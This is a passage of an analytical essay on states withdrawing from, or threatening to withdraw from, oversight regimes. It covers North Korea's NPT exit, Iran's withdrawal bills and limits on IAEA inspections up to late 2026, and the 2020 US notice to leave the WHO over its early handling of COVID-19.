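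The Council now took five days to adopt Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the NPT. The demand for a retraction fits the view that North Korea had announced an exit without completing it, while the demand for a return suggests that it had left. The Council did not have to settle the question, because it can impose sanctions on states whether or not they belong to the NPT.

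The Security Council imposed sanctions in response to North Korea's nuclear test, having imposed none over its withdrawal. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*, written before the 2005 review conference, had already described the Council's continued silence as a dangerous message to other states considering withdrawal. Acting earlier would have required China's consent, which the United States had been unable to get in 1993 or 2003, and the test did more to change China's position than any argument about Article X.

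Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 under a further agreement in the Six-Party Talks. They confirmed that five facilities had shut down and put new seals on them. The monitoring followed agreed terms, as it had from 1994 to 2002, and North Korea did not concede that its old safeguards agreement applied. In September 2008 it asked the agency to remove the seals from the reprocessing plant, and in April 2009 it ended all cooperation. It tested a second nuclear device the following month and had carried out six tests by September 2017.

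### Why nobody has ruled on its membership

The IAEA says it cannot decide the question because it is not a party to the NPT. According to its fact sheet, three other possible authorities had issued no agreed statement: the member states together, the Security Council, and the depositaries. The depositaries are Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which keep the treaty's official documents and receive states' notices of joining.

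The member states met in Geneva at the end of April 2003 to prepare for their next review conference, and had to decide whether North Korea should have a seat. The depositaries disagreed about its status, and the Council had said nothing to settle the question. The chair, László Molnár of Hungary, feared a "procedural quagmire", he said in an interview for the Arms Control Association's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*. According to the Acronym Institute, removing North Korea's nameplate would have implied that the withdrawal was accepted, while putting it in its usual place would have implied that the withdrawal was still in doubt. Molnár kept the nameplate himself, so it was off the table without having been formally removed, and the meeting went ahead.

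North Korea's status has stayed unsettled because either ruling would cause problems for the other parties. Accepting the exit would confirm that a state can break the treaty, leave on one day's or three months' notice, and build a bomb free of its treaty obligations. Rejecting it would leave the parties with a nuclear-armed member that they cannot inspect or persuade to comply. It would also commit them to a test of what counts as an adequate reason for leaving, which they might one day have to apply to themselves. Review conferences decide by consensus, so a few objections can block a ruling. Leaving the matter open also spares negotiators an argument about whether North Korea would be rejoining the treaty or resuming compliance with it.

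Some official language suggests that North Korea is still bound by the NPT. In 2005, the G8 group of large economies called on it to "return to full compliance with the NPT". The UN's current total of 191 parties also seems to include North Korea, since the 193 UN members, less India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, plus the Holy See and Palestine, make 191. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement* (2024), a resolution of the agency's annual conference, member states called on North Korea to "come into full compliance with the NPT" and treated its safeguards agreement as still to be carried out.

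The same resolution contains a more careful statement, that North Korea "cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon State" under the treaty. The NPT reserves that status for countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so the statement is true whether or not North Korea is still a party. Governments that disagree about the withdrawal can therefore all vote for it.

### Attempts to make leaving harder

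Changing Article X is close to impossible. An amendment needs approval from a majority of all the parties, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. Even then it binds only the states that ratify it, so a government could keep its exit open by not ratifying. Reformers have therefore tried to attach consequences to withdrawal instead.

In 2004 a panel of former leaders and senior officials, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, proposed that any notice of withdrawal should trigger an immediate check on whether the state had complied with the treaty, ordered by the Security Council if necessary. Inspectors would use the notice period to find out whether the state was leaving to cover up a breach. The state would have to admit them, which North Korea had refused to do after giving notice in 1993 and 2003.

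Bunn and Timerbaev describe several more ideas that governments brought to the 2005 review conference. The European Union wanted a departing state to freeze nuclear equipment obtained from abroad, so that the IAEA could oversee its dismantling or return to the supplier. Japan proposed that suppliers write a right of return into their contracts. The United States asked for a prompt Council meeting after any notice of withdrawal. Russia favoured political measures that would make governments take more responsibility for a decision to leave, without revising the treaty's provisions.

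A supplier's right to take back nuclear equipment and material would have done little in North Korea's case. The Soviet Union had trained its engineers since the 1950s and supplied a research reactor in the 1960s, but North Korea learned to mine and refine its own uranium, and built the 5-megawatt reactor and the reprocessing plant itself. No supplier could reclaim those plants or the training. The continued safeguards that the European Union called for would have covered the home-built plants, but would still have depended on North Korea letting inspectors in. Return clauses should matter more to a state with imported reactors and fuel, because the supplier could take them back.

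After the conference failed, Bunn and Timerbaev urged the Security Council and the IAEA to issue statements of their own on what would follow a withdrawal. They thought the Council could delay, prevent or set conditions for an exit that threatened the peace.

The Security Council partly addressed the problem of withdrawal in September 2009 with Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously at a meeting of heads of state and government. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", including the reasons the state gave, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to make nuclear exports conditional on a right to demand the return of what they had supplied, and urged them to require that safeguards on those items continue.

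This improved on the silence of 2003, but it created few duties. The Council promised to discuss a withdrawal without saying what it would do about one, and each permanent member kept its veto. The export terms are recommendations that become binding only if a supplier puts them into a contract and the buyer accepts them. A supplier competing for a reactor sale has a reason to leave them out.

The 2010 review conference adopted a final document that included the formula about North Korea's status. On withdrawal in general, the document mostly recorded the views of numerous states, since the parties could not agree on new rules. Many non-aligned countries were wary of any reading of Article X that would narrow what they regarded as a sovereign right. They had some reason to be wary, because the consequences would fall on states without nuclear weapons, and some of the states proposing them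 had nuclear weapons and were slow to disarm. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document, over disputes unrelated to withdrawal.

### The 2026 review conference

The next conference met in New York for four weeks and closed on 22 May 2026. Withdrawal was again a subject for discussion, but the parties could not agree on even a sentence about the one state that had announced it was leaving. The first draft of the outcome document and several revisions mentioned North Korea and the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, but the last version did not, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the paragraph was removed in the final round, apparently because Russia objected. South Korea's delegate regretted that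 the text could not convey "even a simple message" about the North.

Even after the paragraph was dropped, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, declined to put the document to the delegates, chiefly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a line about Iran. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) quotes Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, as saying that successive revisions had become "less and less grounded" in current conflicts and proliferation risks.

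Russia's apparent objection is a considerable change from 2005, when it told the parties that withdrawal was exceptionally sensitive and that they should make it less likely. In 2024 it signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea. Russia is also one of the three depositaries and holds a veto on the Security Council, so a joint ruling on North Korea's membership is probably less likely than it was in 2003. The next review conference is due in 2031.

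### North Korea's position in 2026

The IAEA's members decide by vote at their annual conference, so a few objectors cannot block a resolution. On 17 September 2026 they reaffirmed that North Korea cannot be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and called on it to stop all related activities immediately. The resolution passed by 103 votes to 6, with 14 abstentions and Russia and China among those against, according to 김 (2026), in *IAEA 총회 “북한 핵보유국 지위 인정 안한다” 결의*, a South Korean newspaper report.

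Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, had dismissed the conference's appeals in advance. The Korea Times' *NK leader's sister dismisses IAEA's denuclearization calls, reiterates nuclear status* (2026) quotes her as saying that North Korea's nuclear position was "permanently settled physically and legally" and that no meeting could affect its will to defend "the supreme interests of the state". The phrase "supreme interests" recalls Article X. "Legally" probably refers to North Korea's own laws, since it passed a law on the use of nuclear weapons in 2022 and wrote its nuclear policy into the constitution the next year. Neither step affects its status under the treaty.

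After the vote, North Korea's foreign ministry called the country's nuclear status irreversible, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible' after UN atomic agency rebuke* (2026). Kim Yo-jong accused the IAEA of double standards for ignoring American nuclear weapons in Europe and American plans to share nuclear submarine technology with South Korea. She also denied that the agency had any authority to interfere, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea rejects IAEA resolution, vows to maintain nuclear force* (2026). North Korea made the same charge of bias in 1993, but it no longer uses the charge to justify leaving or to win a better inspection arrangement.

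The agency now follows the programme from satellite images and published information. In November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that North Korea had begun another extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon in mid-September and finished its exterior by late October. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists two further sites where North Korea probably enriches uranium, Kangson and Kusong. An annex at Kangson appears to have started operating in January. Inspectors with access could measure how much enriched uranium a plant produces, which satellite images cannot show.

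North Korea is still under UN sanctions. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) think it wants recognition as a nuclear state so that it can demand an end to the sanctions. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, has said he could return to talks if the United States drops its hostile policy and respects North Korea's nuclear status.

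## Iran: two decades of threatening to leave the NPT

Iran has threatened to leave the NPT since at least 2006 but has never given notice of withdrawal. In that time the IAEA's board has twice referred it to the Security Council, and Israel and the United States have twice gone to war with it. Iran has usually responded by reducing what inspectors may see.

### The 2006 referral

In 2003 the IAEA established that Iran had worked on uranium enrichment in secret for about eighteen years. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that splits most easily, and a bomb needs a much higher share than reactor fuel. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. On 4 February 2006 it voted by 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report the case to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad hinted that Iran might stop working within the treaty.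 In May, members of parliament wrote to the UN Secretary-General threatening to make the government leave the treaty.

Iran took a more modest step. Since December 2003 it had voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit places a state has not declared as nuclear sites. It stopped in February 2006, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran had signed the protocol but not ratified it, so it could end this access without breaking a binding duty. Inspectors continued to visit its declared sites.

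The Security Council then demanded that Iran halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency. When Iran refused, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists six resolutions from 2006 to 2010, including Resolution 1737, which ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment.

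In March 2007, days after a new round of sanctions, Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older version of the rule lets a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Iran had accepted the modified version in 2003, and the board maintains that no state can drop it unilaterally. Dropping it was a more serious step than ending the Additional Protocol, because Iran was now withholding information it had a duty to give.

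A deal with six powers in 2015 suspended the UN sanctions, and Iran applied the protocol again from January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018. In January 2020 Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said Iran would leave the NPT if European governments took its case to the Security Council. Iran stopped applying the protocol for a second time in February 2021, but again stayed in the treaty.

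### From the June 2025 finding to the return of sanctions

The next adverse finding arose from a dispute over man-made uranium particles, which inspectors had found at places Iran had never declared and which Iran had not credibly explained. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resolution the board adopted on 12 June 2025, names three such places and links them to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over this material was non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It put off deciding when to report this to the Security Council.

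UN Geneva (2025) reported that the resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it. According to DW, Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its plant at Fordow.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law its president signed on 2 July. In Cairo on 9 September, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the agency agreed on an arrangement for resuming inspections. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* reports that the arrangement covered every facility in the country and provided for reports on the bombed ones and the material in them. Access would depend on Iran's new internal procedures.

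Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile begun the process to restore UN sanctions, citing Iran's violations of the 2015 deal. The old resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto a resolution to do so. The Council had designed the process this way so that a veto could not block the sanctions, and Russia and China were unable to stop them from returning on 28 September. On 26 September President Masoud Pezeshkian had said that Iran would not leave the NPT over the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement instead.

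Some inspections continued. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the board on 19 November that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about the enriched uranium and the bombed sites (JURIST, *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*, 2025). Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) says the demand prompted Iran to formally cancel the Cairo arrangement. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

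### The date of the finding

On 10 June 2026 the board adopted another resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. Accounts differ on when the board found Iran in non-compliance. The Arms Control Association dates the finding to this resolution and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes of June 2025. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) describes findings in both 2025 and 2026.

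In its resolution of 12 June 2025, the board "finds" that Iran's failures constitute non-compliance. In the later resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), the board only "recalls" that they do and cites the 2025 resolution as the source, so the two texts contain a single finding. The board added in the 2026 resolution that Iran had done nothing to remedy the breach and had kept the agency from verifying its declared uranium for a year.

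Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued in September 2026 that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks. The attacks may explain some of the access inspectors have lacked since June 2025, but the board made its finding the day before they began.

### The referral of September 2026

The board referred the case to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Two more states voted in favour than in June, when the board had the same members.

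The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with fellow sponsors France, Germany and the United States, explained why the referral had taken fifteen months. The board had put it off in June 2025 and at four later meetings to give Iran time to change course, but Iran had not improved its cooperation and had blocked all inspections since June.

Russia and China could not stop the referral because the board has no vetoes, but they can stop the Council from acting on it. (FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) states that a board resolution needs two-thirds of the 35 members, but the 2025 finding passed with 19 votes.) On the day of the vote, they issued a joint statement with Iran saying that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. They also deny that the old sanctions have validly returned.

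Russia and China both supported the 2006 referral. Since then, Russia has broken with the West over Ukraine and signed a partnership treaty with Iran, and China has become the main buyer of Iranian oil. Both also object that the chief sponsor of the later referral was at war with Iran. They would have to abandon several positions at once to allow new sanctions.

A referral still has some value without Council action. The sponsors argued that the agency's authority would suffer if the board never sent the report its Statute requires. Governments that want to impose their own sanctions can also cite a formal decision by a technical body. But the sponsors acknowledged that Council members were already receiving Grossi's reports under the restored resolutions, so the referral gave them little new information. Those resolutions already require Iran to stop enriching uranium. The 2006 referral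 led to new demands and penalties, but by 2026 both were already formally in place, and two permanent members did not recognise them.

This also meant that the threat of referral gave Iran little reason to cooperate. For fifteen months the board offered Iran a way to avoid a referral that would do it little harm. To accept, Iran would have had to show inspectors its uranium while it still feared attack.

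### The withdrawal bills

Iran had warned two days before the vote that it would retaliate, but the first reaction from its mission in Vienna did not mention retaliation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The threat to leave the NPT came from a member of parliament, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, who submitted a withdrawal bill on 20 September and asked for the most urgent procedure. He argued that after two attacks membership brought Iran only harm, according to an Egyptian news report, Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026).

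The same report quotes a colleague, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani of the national security committee, as saying Iran would not leave because senior officials had ruled it out. He thought Iran should withdraw only if it had a nuclear weapon, and that even a debate in parliament could be damaging.

Parliament has moved slowly, though it says the matter is urgent. On 29 September a deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider withdrawal and examine the international implications, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). On 28 October the committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said the plan was legally ready if the country had the will, according to 李's *伊朗议会官员：退出《不扩散核武器条约》计划已准备就绪* (2026). On 15 November another senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's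 state broadcaster.

On 23 November Azizi again said that parliament was ready. He said members had registered several bills and were waiting for the country's leaders to agree, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026), a Russian state news report. At about the same time, Baghaei said that the matter was under discussion but that the treaty applied to Iran as long as it was a member, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). Iran had still not given notice under Article X.

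The bills suit a government that wants to threaten withdrawal without committing itself. Its leaders can let members of parliament press for withdrawal and still tell other governments that nothing has changed. In Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026), Azizi described parliament's role as giving officials "legal cover" once the state had decided.

Iran has also changed its stated condition for leaving. Zarif tied withdrawal to the return of Iran's case to the Security Council. The old sanctions came back in 2025 and the referral to the Council followed in 2026, but Iran stayed in the treaty both times. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, now says that Iran could leave if the fighting resumes. Other governments have reason to discount such warnings, though Iran made the earlier ones before its nuclear sites were attacked.

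### Why withholding access is cheaper than leaving

The main practical benefit of leaving the NPT would be an end to inspections, which Iran has largely achieved already. It allowed visits to some undamaged sites in 2025, but the IAEA had no access to any declared facility between June and September 2026, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), another joint Western statement. Iran had also not told the agency exactly where a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan was.

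The IAEA estimates that before the 2025 strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms are at one site but cannot verify this.

Staying in the treaty lets Iran present all this as a temporary consequence of war. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the board as Iran's ambassador that his country had "neither stopped nor suspended" its safeguards obligations but was unable to perform them. He cited Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention, which cover performance that has become impossible and a fundamental change of circumstances. He also noted that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons.

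This defence has some force for damaged buildings in a country under attack, but it covers only part of what Iran has withheld, since Iran could report where its uranium is without admitting inspectors. Article 61 also applies only when something indispensable to carrying out the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, and danger to inspectors does not meet that condition. The Western governments add that the agency sees no current technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out. Najafi also argues that the agency has never reported a diversion of material, but the 2025 finding was about Iran's failure to cooperate. Still, Russia and China can cite the defence when they oppose action against Iran. If Iran left the NPT, they would instead have to defend its departure from a treaty they both want to keep.

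Membership also preserves Iran's claim to peaceful nuclear technology. Russia built and fuels the country's only power reactor, at Bushehr. The main nuclear exporters, including Russia, have agreed as a general rule to supply only states whose whole programmes are under safeguards, and Iran's safeguards agreement would lapse with its membership. Iran can also still offer access in a negotiation. Pezeshkian said on 24 September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran would lose the threat to leave by carrying it out, but it can restore inspections one site at a time and stop them again.

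Iran would gain little legal freedom by giving this up. The Security Council's resolutions would still bind it, and it would still be answerable for earlier breaches. It would have a stronger case under Article X than North Korea had, since an attack on nuclear facilities under safeguards is surely an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject. But it would still have to announce its exit and then wait three months while its enemies decided what to do.

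Withholding access involves no such announcement or date. Iran has done it in stages, starting with access under a voluntary protocol and ending with access required by the core of its safeguards agreement. Other governments have had to argue about whether each step justified a response. Iran is again under UN sanctions as a result. Governments that cannot see its uranium may also assume the worst about it, which could make another attack more likely.

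### What the strikes taught Iran

The strikes can support opposite conclusions about leaving the NPT. Haji-Deligani concludes that membership did not protect Iran. Iran accepted inspections for decades, the IAEA's board ruled against it, and Israel attacked the next day. On this view, an adverse finding gives an enemy a justification to attack, so a state that expects such a finding should leave first.

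The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Israel could not have prepared such a campaign in a day, and UN Geneva's report on the vote already mentioned an impending attack. The second war began without any new finding. The 2025 resolution may have helped Israel and the United States defend their actions, but they would probably have attacked without it. Leaving the treaty would not have removed the uranium and centrifuges they wanted to destroy.

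But Bakhshayesh Ardestani's warning suggests that fear of attack helps to keep Iran in the treaty. If Iran announced its withdrawal before it had a weapon, it would confirm the suspicion that led to the strikes while it was still unable to deter another attack. His account of orders from above fits this, as does the leadership's failure to act on bills that its own allies call urgent.

The timing of the debate does not show which of these views is right. The bills appeared during renewed fighting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the week of the referral the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. But Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that the debate was still intense in mid-November, when the American midterm results seemed to have made a new full-scale attack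 less likely.

Both arguments depend on how much leaving would change the risk of attack. Fear keeps Iran's leaders in the treaty only to the extent that they think leaving makes an attack more likely. One limited strike, followed by restraint, might convince them that leaving is much more dangerous than staying, and so discourage withdrawal. Repeated attacks while Iran is a member make staying more dangerous and narrow the difference. Rezaei's condition follows this reasoning, because once the bombing has resumed, Iran has less to lose by leaving.

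A higher *p* also gives Iran more reason to want a weapon, and it need not leave the treaty first. Bakhshayesh Ardestani prefers getting the weapon before withdrawing, so that Iran would not spend the dangerous three-month notice period without one. Other states would also find this harder to counter than an open exit, because they would receive notice only after the breakout had succeeded.

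## The United States and the WHO, 2020 to 2021: a notice given and withdrawn

The WHO had made no finding against the United States when President Donald Trump gave notice in July 2020 that the country would leave. Trump complained that the organisation had declared the COVID-19 emergency too late and had deferred to China, where the outbreak began. Unlike North Korea and Iran, which wanted a supervising body to leave them alone, the United States wanted one to be harder on another member. Joe Biden withdrew the notice on the day he became president, more than five months before the exit was due to take effect.

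### How the WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which WHO members adopted in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, are binding rules on reporting and containing outbreaks. They allow the WHO's Director-General to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which in 2020 was the organisation's highest level of alert. Before deciding, the Director-General convenes a committee of outside experts, who hear from the affected state and give advice. The Director-General can also issue non-binding recommendations, for instance on travel.

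The process depends heavily on what the affected state reports. A government must assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours, and has another 24 hours to notify the WHO if it might be an international emergency. It must notify the WHO if the outbreak meets two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response noted in *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO members had requested, that the 2005 rules made it harder for the Director-General to act immediately and independently, because they added requirements to meet first.

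### What was known in January 2020

The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, through media reports and a public bulletin from the city's health commission. It asked China for details the next day, and on 3 January Chinese officials described 44 cases. The WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

The main unknown was whether the virus spread between people. On 14 January Maria Van Kerkhove, an American epidemiologist at the WHO, told reporters that limited spread was "certainly possible". Hours later the organisation tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of spread between people. Thailand had already confirmed the first case outside China. Chinese experts publicly confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January.

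The emergency committee met on 22 January. Its chair, Didier Houssin, described the 16 members as split "50/50, even", according to the medical news site ContagionLive. That day China announced new containment measures in Wuhan, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked the committee to meet again on 23 January. According to the WHO (2020) statement on the two meetings, Chinese officials now reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, as well as fourth-generation cases in Wuhan, meaning the virus had passed along a chain of several people.

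The committee was still divided. According to a press summary by KFF, an American health policy organisation, members who thought a declaration premature cited the small number of cases abroad and China's efforts at containment. Health Policy Watch reported that China's new information had also reassured them that the Wuhan lockdown was a precaution, not a response to an unreported change in the pattern of infections. Several members disliked having to choose between a full emergency and none, and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros did not declare an emergency.

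On 28 January Tedros met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing, and two days later the committee met again. China now had 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly fourteen times as many as a week earlier, and 170 deaths. Another 18 countries had 83 cases between them. Seven of those patients had not travelled to China, and the virus had spread from person to person in three of the countries. The committee recommended a declaration, and Tedros made one the same day.

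The WHO took great care not to offend China when it announced the emergency. In the WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020), the committee praised China's "commitment to transparency" and asked the world to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". It also advised against travel or trade restrictions. Ravelo (2020), in *WHO declares coronavirus outbreak a global public health emergency*, reported Tedros as saying that the decision reflected the risk to other countries and was not a judgement on China's handling of the epidemic.

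Trump's complaint about the timing has some support. The Independent Panel concluded in hindsight that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, about eight days before the WHO declared one. But the panel was more troubled that most governments then waited until March to take serious action, and it called February 2020 "a lost month". Governments that ignored the declaration for a month would probably have wasted much of an extra week as well.

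### Praise in public, complaints in private

The charge of deference is harder to assess because it concerns what WHO officials believed as well as what they said. The best evidence comes from leaked recordings of internal WHO meetings, which the Associated Press used in *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020).

By 5 January three Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's full genome, which other countries needed to develop tests. A confidential order from China's National Health Commission barred laboratories from publishing about the virus without permission. The government laboratories released their sequences only after a team in Shanghai published one on 11 January, and the authorities temporarily closed that team's laboratory the next day. China then took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed data on patients.

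The WHO publicly thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately", but in meetings in the week of 6 January its staff complained that they had too little information to plan. Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, said that Chinese officials were passing on news "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Michael Ryan, the head of emergencies, thought it was time to "shift gears" and press harder. He added that the WHO had publicly rebuked Tanzania the previous September for giving too little information about a suspected Ebola outbreak, and that it had to be consistent. But when Tedros declared the emergency, he thanked China again and did not mention the missing data.

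The WHO had no way to make China cooperate. It could not investigate an outbreak inside a country without that country's consent, and Ryan acknowledged that little could be done while China supplied the minimum the regulations required. Staff discussed how to ask for more without angering the authorities. They worried about losing the access they had and about getting Chinese scientists into trouble. But Galea rejected China's wish to approve information before the WHO passed it to other countries.

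The recordings are good evidence of the staff's frustration. To protect its sources, the Associated Press did not give the WHO the audio or transcripts, and the officials named declined to answer questions without them. But the public later heard extracts in a television documentary (Taddonio 2021, *In Public, the World Health Organization Praised China's Early COVID Response*). The WHO's motive for praising China is less certain. The reporters inferred that the praise was "likely" a way to get more information, but they also found that WHO experts sincerely admired how fast Chinese scientists had identified the virus.

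If the praise was a tactic, it had limited success. After Tedros's visit, China agreed to admit an international team, which worked there from 16 to 24 February. But Medical Xpress' *Recordings reveal WHO's analysis of pandemic in private* (2020) reports that information remained sparse throughout that month. Van Kerkhove said internally that the agency lacked the detail to say which measures had worked, and shortly afterwards Tedros told reporters that China was "doing many good things". A later investigation, summarised in ABC News' *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins turned toxic*, found that the Chinese government froze meaningful efforts to trace the virus's origins in the first weeks of the outbreak.

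Ali Mokdad, a health researcher at the University of Washington, thought the WHO and China could have saved lives by acting faster, but warned that a more confrontational WHO might have received no information. Adam Kamradt-Scott of the University of Sydney thought China could even have expelled the WHO. He also thought Tedros had gone too far in defending China and had damaged the organisation's credibility.

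Trump preferred the example of Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Director-General during the SARS epidemic of 2003, who recommended against travel to southern China and criticised the government for concealing cases. Her example suggests that a Director-General can criticise China without ruining an investigation. The comparison is imperfect because Brundtland acted before the 2005 regulations added procedural steps. Those steps help explain why Tedros was slower to declare an emergency, but they did not require him to praise China's transparency.

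### The WHO's defence and the panel's verdict

Van Kerkhove defended the WHO's approach in the documentary. She said it raised its concerns with governments directly and in private, and asked China for more information every day. The information it received was not always enough, she said, but that was true of every country in every outbreak she had worked on.

The WHO also rejected the most serious allegation against Tedros. The German magazine Der Spiegel, citing German intelligence, reported that Xi had asked him by phone on 21 January to hold back information about human-to-human transmission and delay declaring a pandemic. Euronews (2020) reported that the WHO called this untrue and said the two men had never spoken by phone. Trump later repeated a version of the story. A secret call is not needed to explain the decision of 22 January, because half the experts advised against a declaration.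 But those experts relied on Chinese officials for most of their data, so China could influence the outcome without asking Tedros for anything.

Six years later the WHO still stood by its response. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) quotes its statement that it had "shared all information it had rapidly and transparently". That may well be true of the case numbers. But WHO staff considered those numbers too thin to plan with and kept this to themselves, though other governments would have wanted to know it.

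The Independent Panel blamed the regulations more than the people applying them. It called the regulations "a conservative instrument" that held back rapid action. The panel found that the WHO had alerted governments to the outbreak quickly, but had based its description of the danger on evidence already confirmed. It argued that, with a new respiratory virus, the WHO could have told governments to assume that people were infecting one another until the evidence showed otherwise.

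The panel recommended that the WHO have authority to publish information and send expert missions immediately. According to The Independent, this included publishing without the affected state's approval and "guaranteed rights of access" for investigators. These powers would reduce the WHO's need to stay on good terms with a secretive government but not eliminate it, because a state can still refuse entry. North Korea kept IAEA inspectors out of its waste sites in 1993 even though the agency had a legal basis for demanding entry.

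### From the funding freeze to the notice

The WHO's caution towards China made it vulnerable to political attack in the United States. It depended on China for information about the virus and on the United States for about $450 million a year, more than any other donor gave. Publicly praising China helped to protect that relationship, but it also gave Trump material for attacking the organisation. Any body that must declare an emergency using evidence held by one powerful member runs a similar risk of being attacked by other members.

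The WHO's praise of China was probably not the only reason for the break. Trump had himself praised China's "transparency" on 24 January 2020 (Michigan Public, 2020). He began accusing the WHO of siding with China in late March, when his own handling of the pandemic was under attack. On 14 April he suspended American funding while his administration reviewed the organisation's conduct. Leading Democrats in Congress said he was deflecting blame, according to *Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (2020). He had an obvious motive to do so, and might have turned against the WHO even if it had been blunter about China. But his case would have been weaker without its months of praise.

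On 18 May, during the WHO's annual assembly, Trump (2020) wrote to Tedros, giving the organisation 30 days to "commit to major substantive improvements". Otherwise, he would make the funding freeze permanent and reconsider American membership. He wanted the WHO to demonstrate its independence from China, but did not specify how.

Several of the letter's accusations, such as that the WHO had stayed silent about withheld data, matched the concerns of the WHO's own staff. Others went beyond the evidence. Trump wrote that the WHO had reaffirmed a Chinese claim that the virus "could not be transmitted between humans", but the WHO had tweeted only that there was no clear evidence of such transmission. He also accused it of suppressing a 31 December warning from Taiwan about human-to-human spread. The Independent Panel describes Taiwan's message as a request for more information, prompted by media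 reports.

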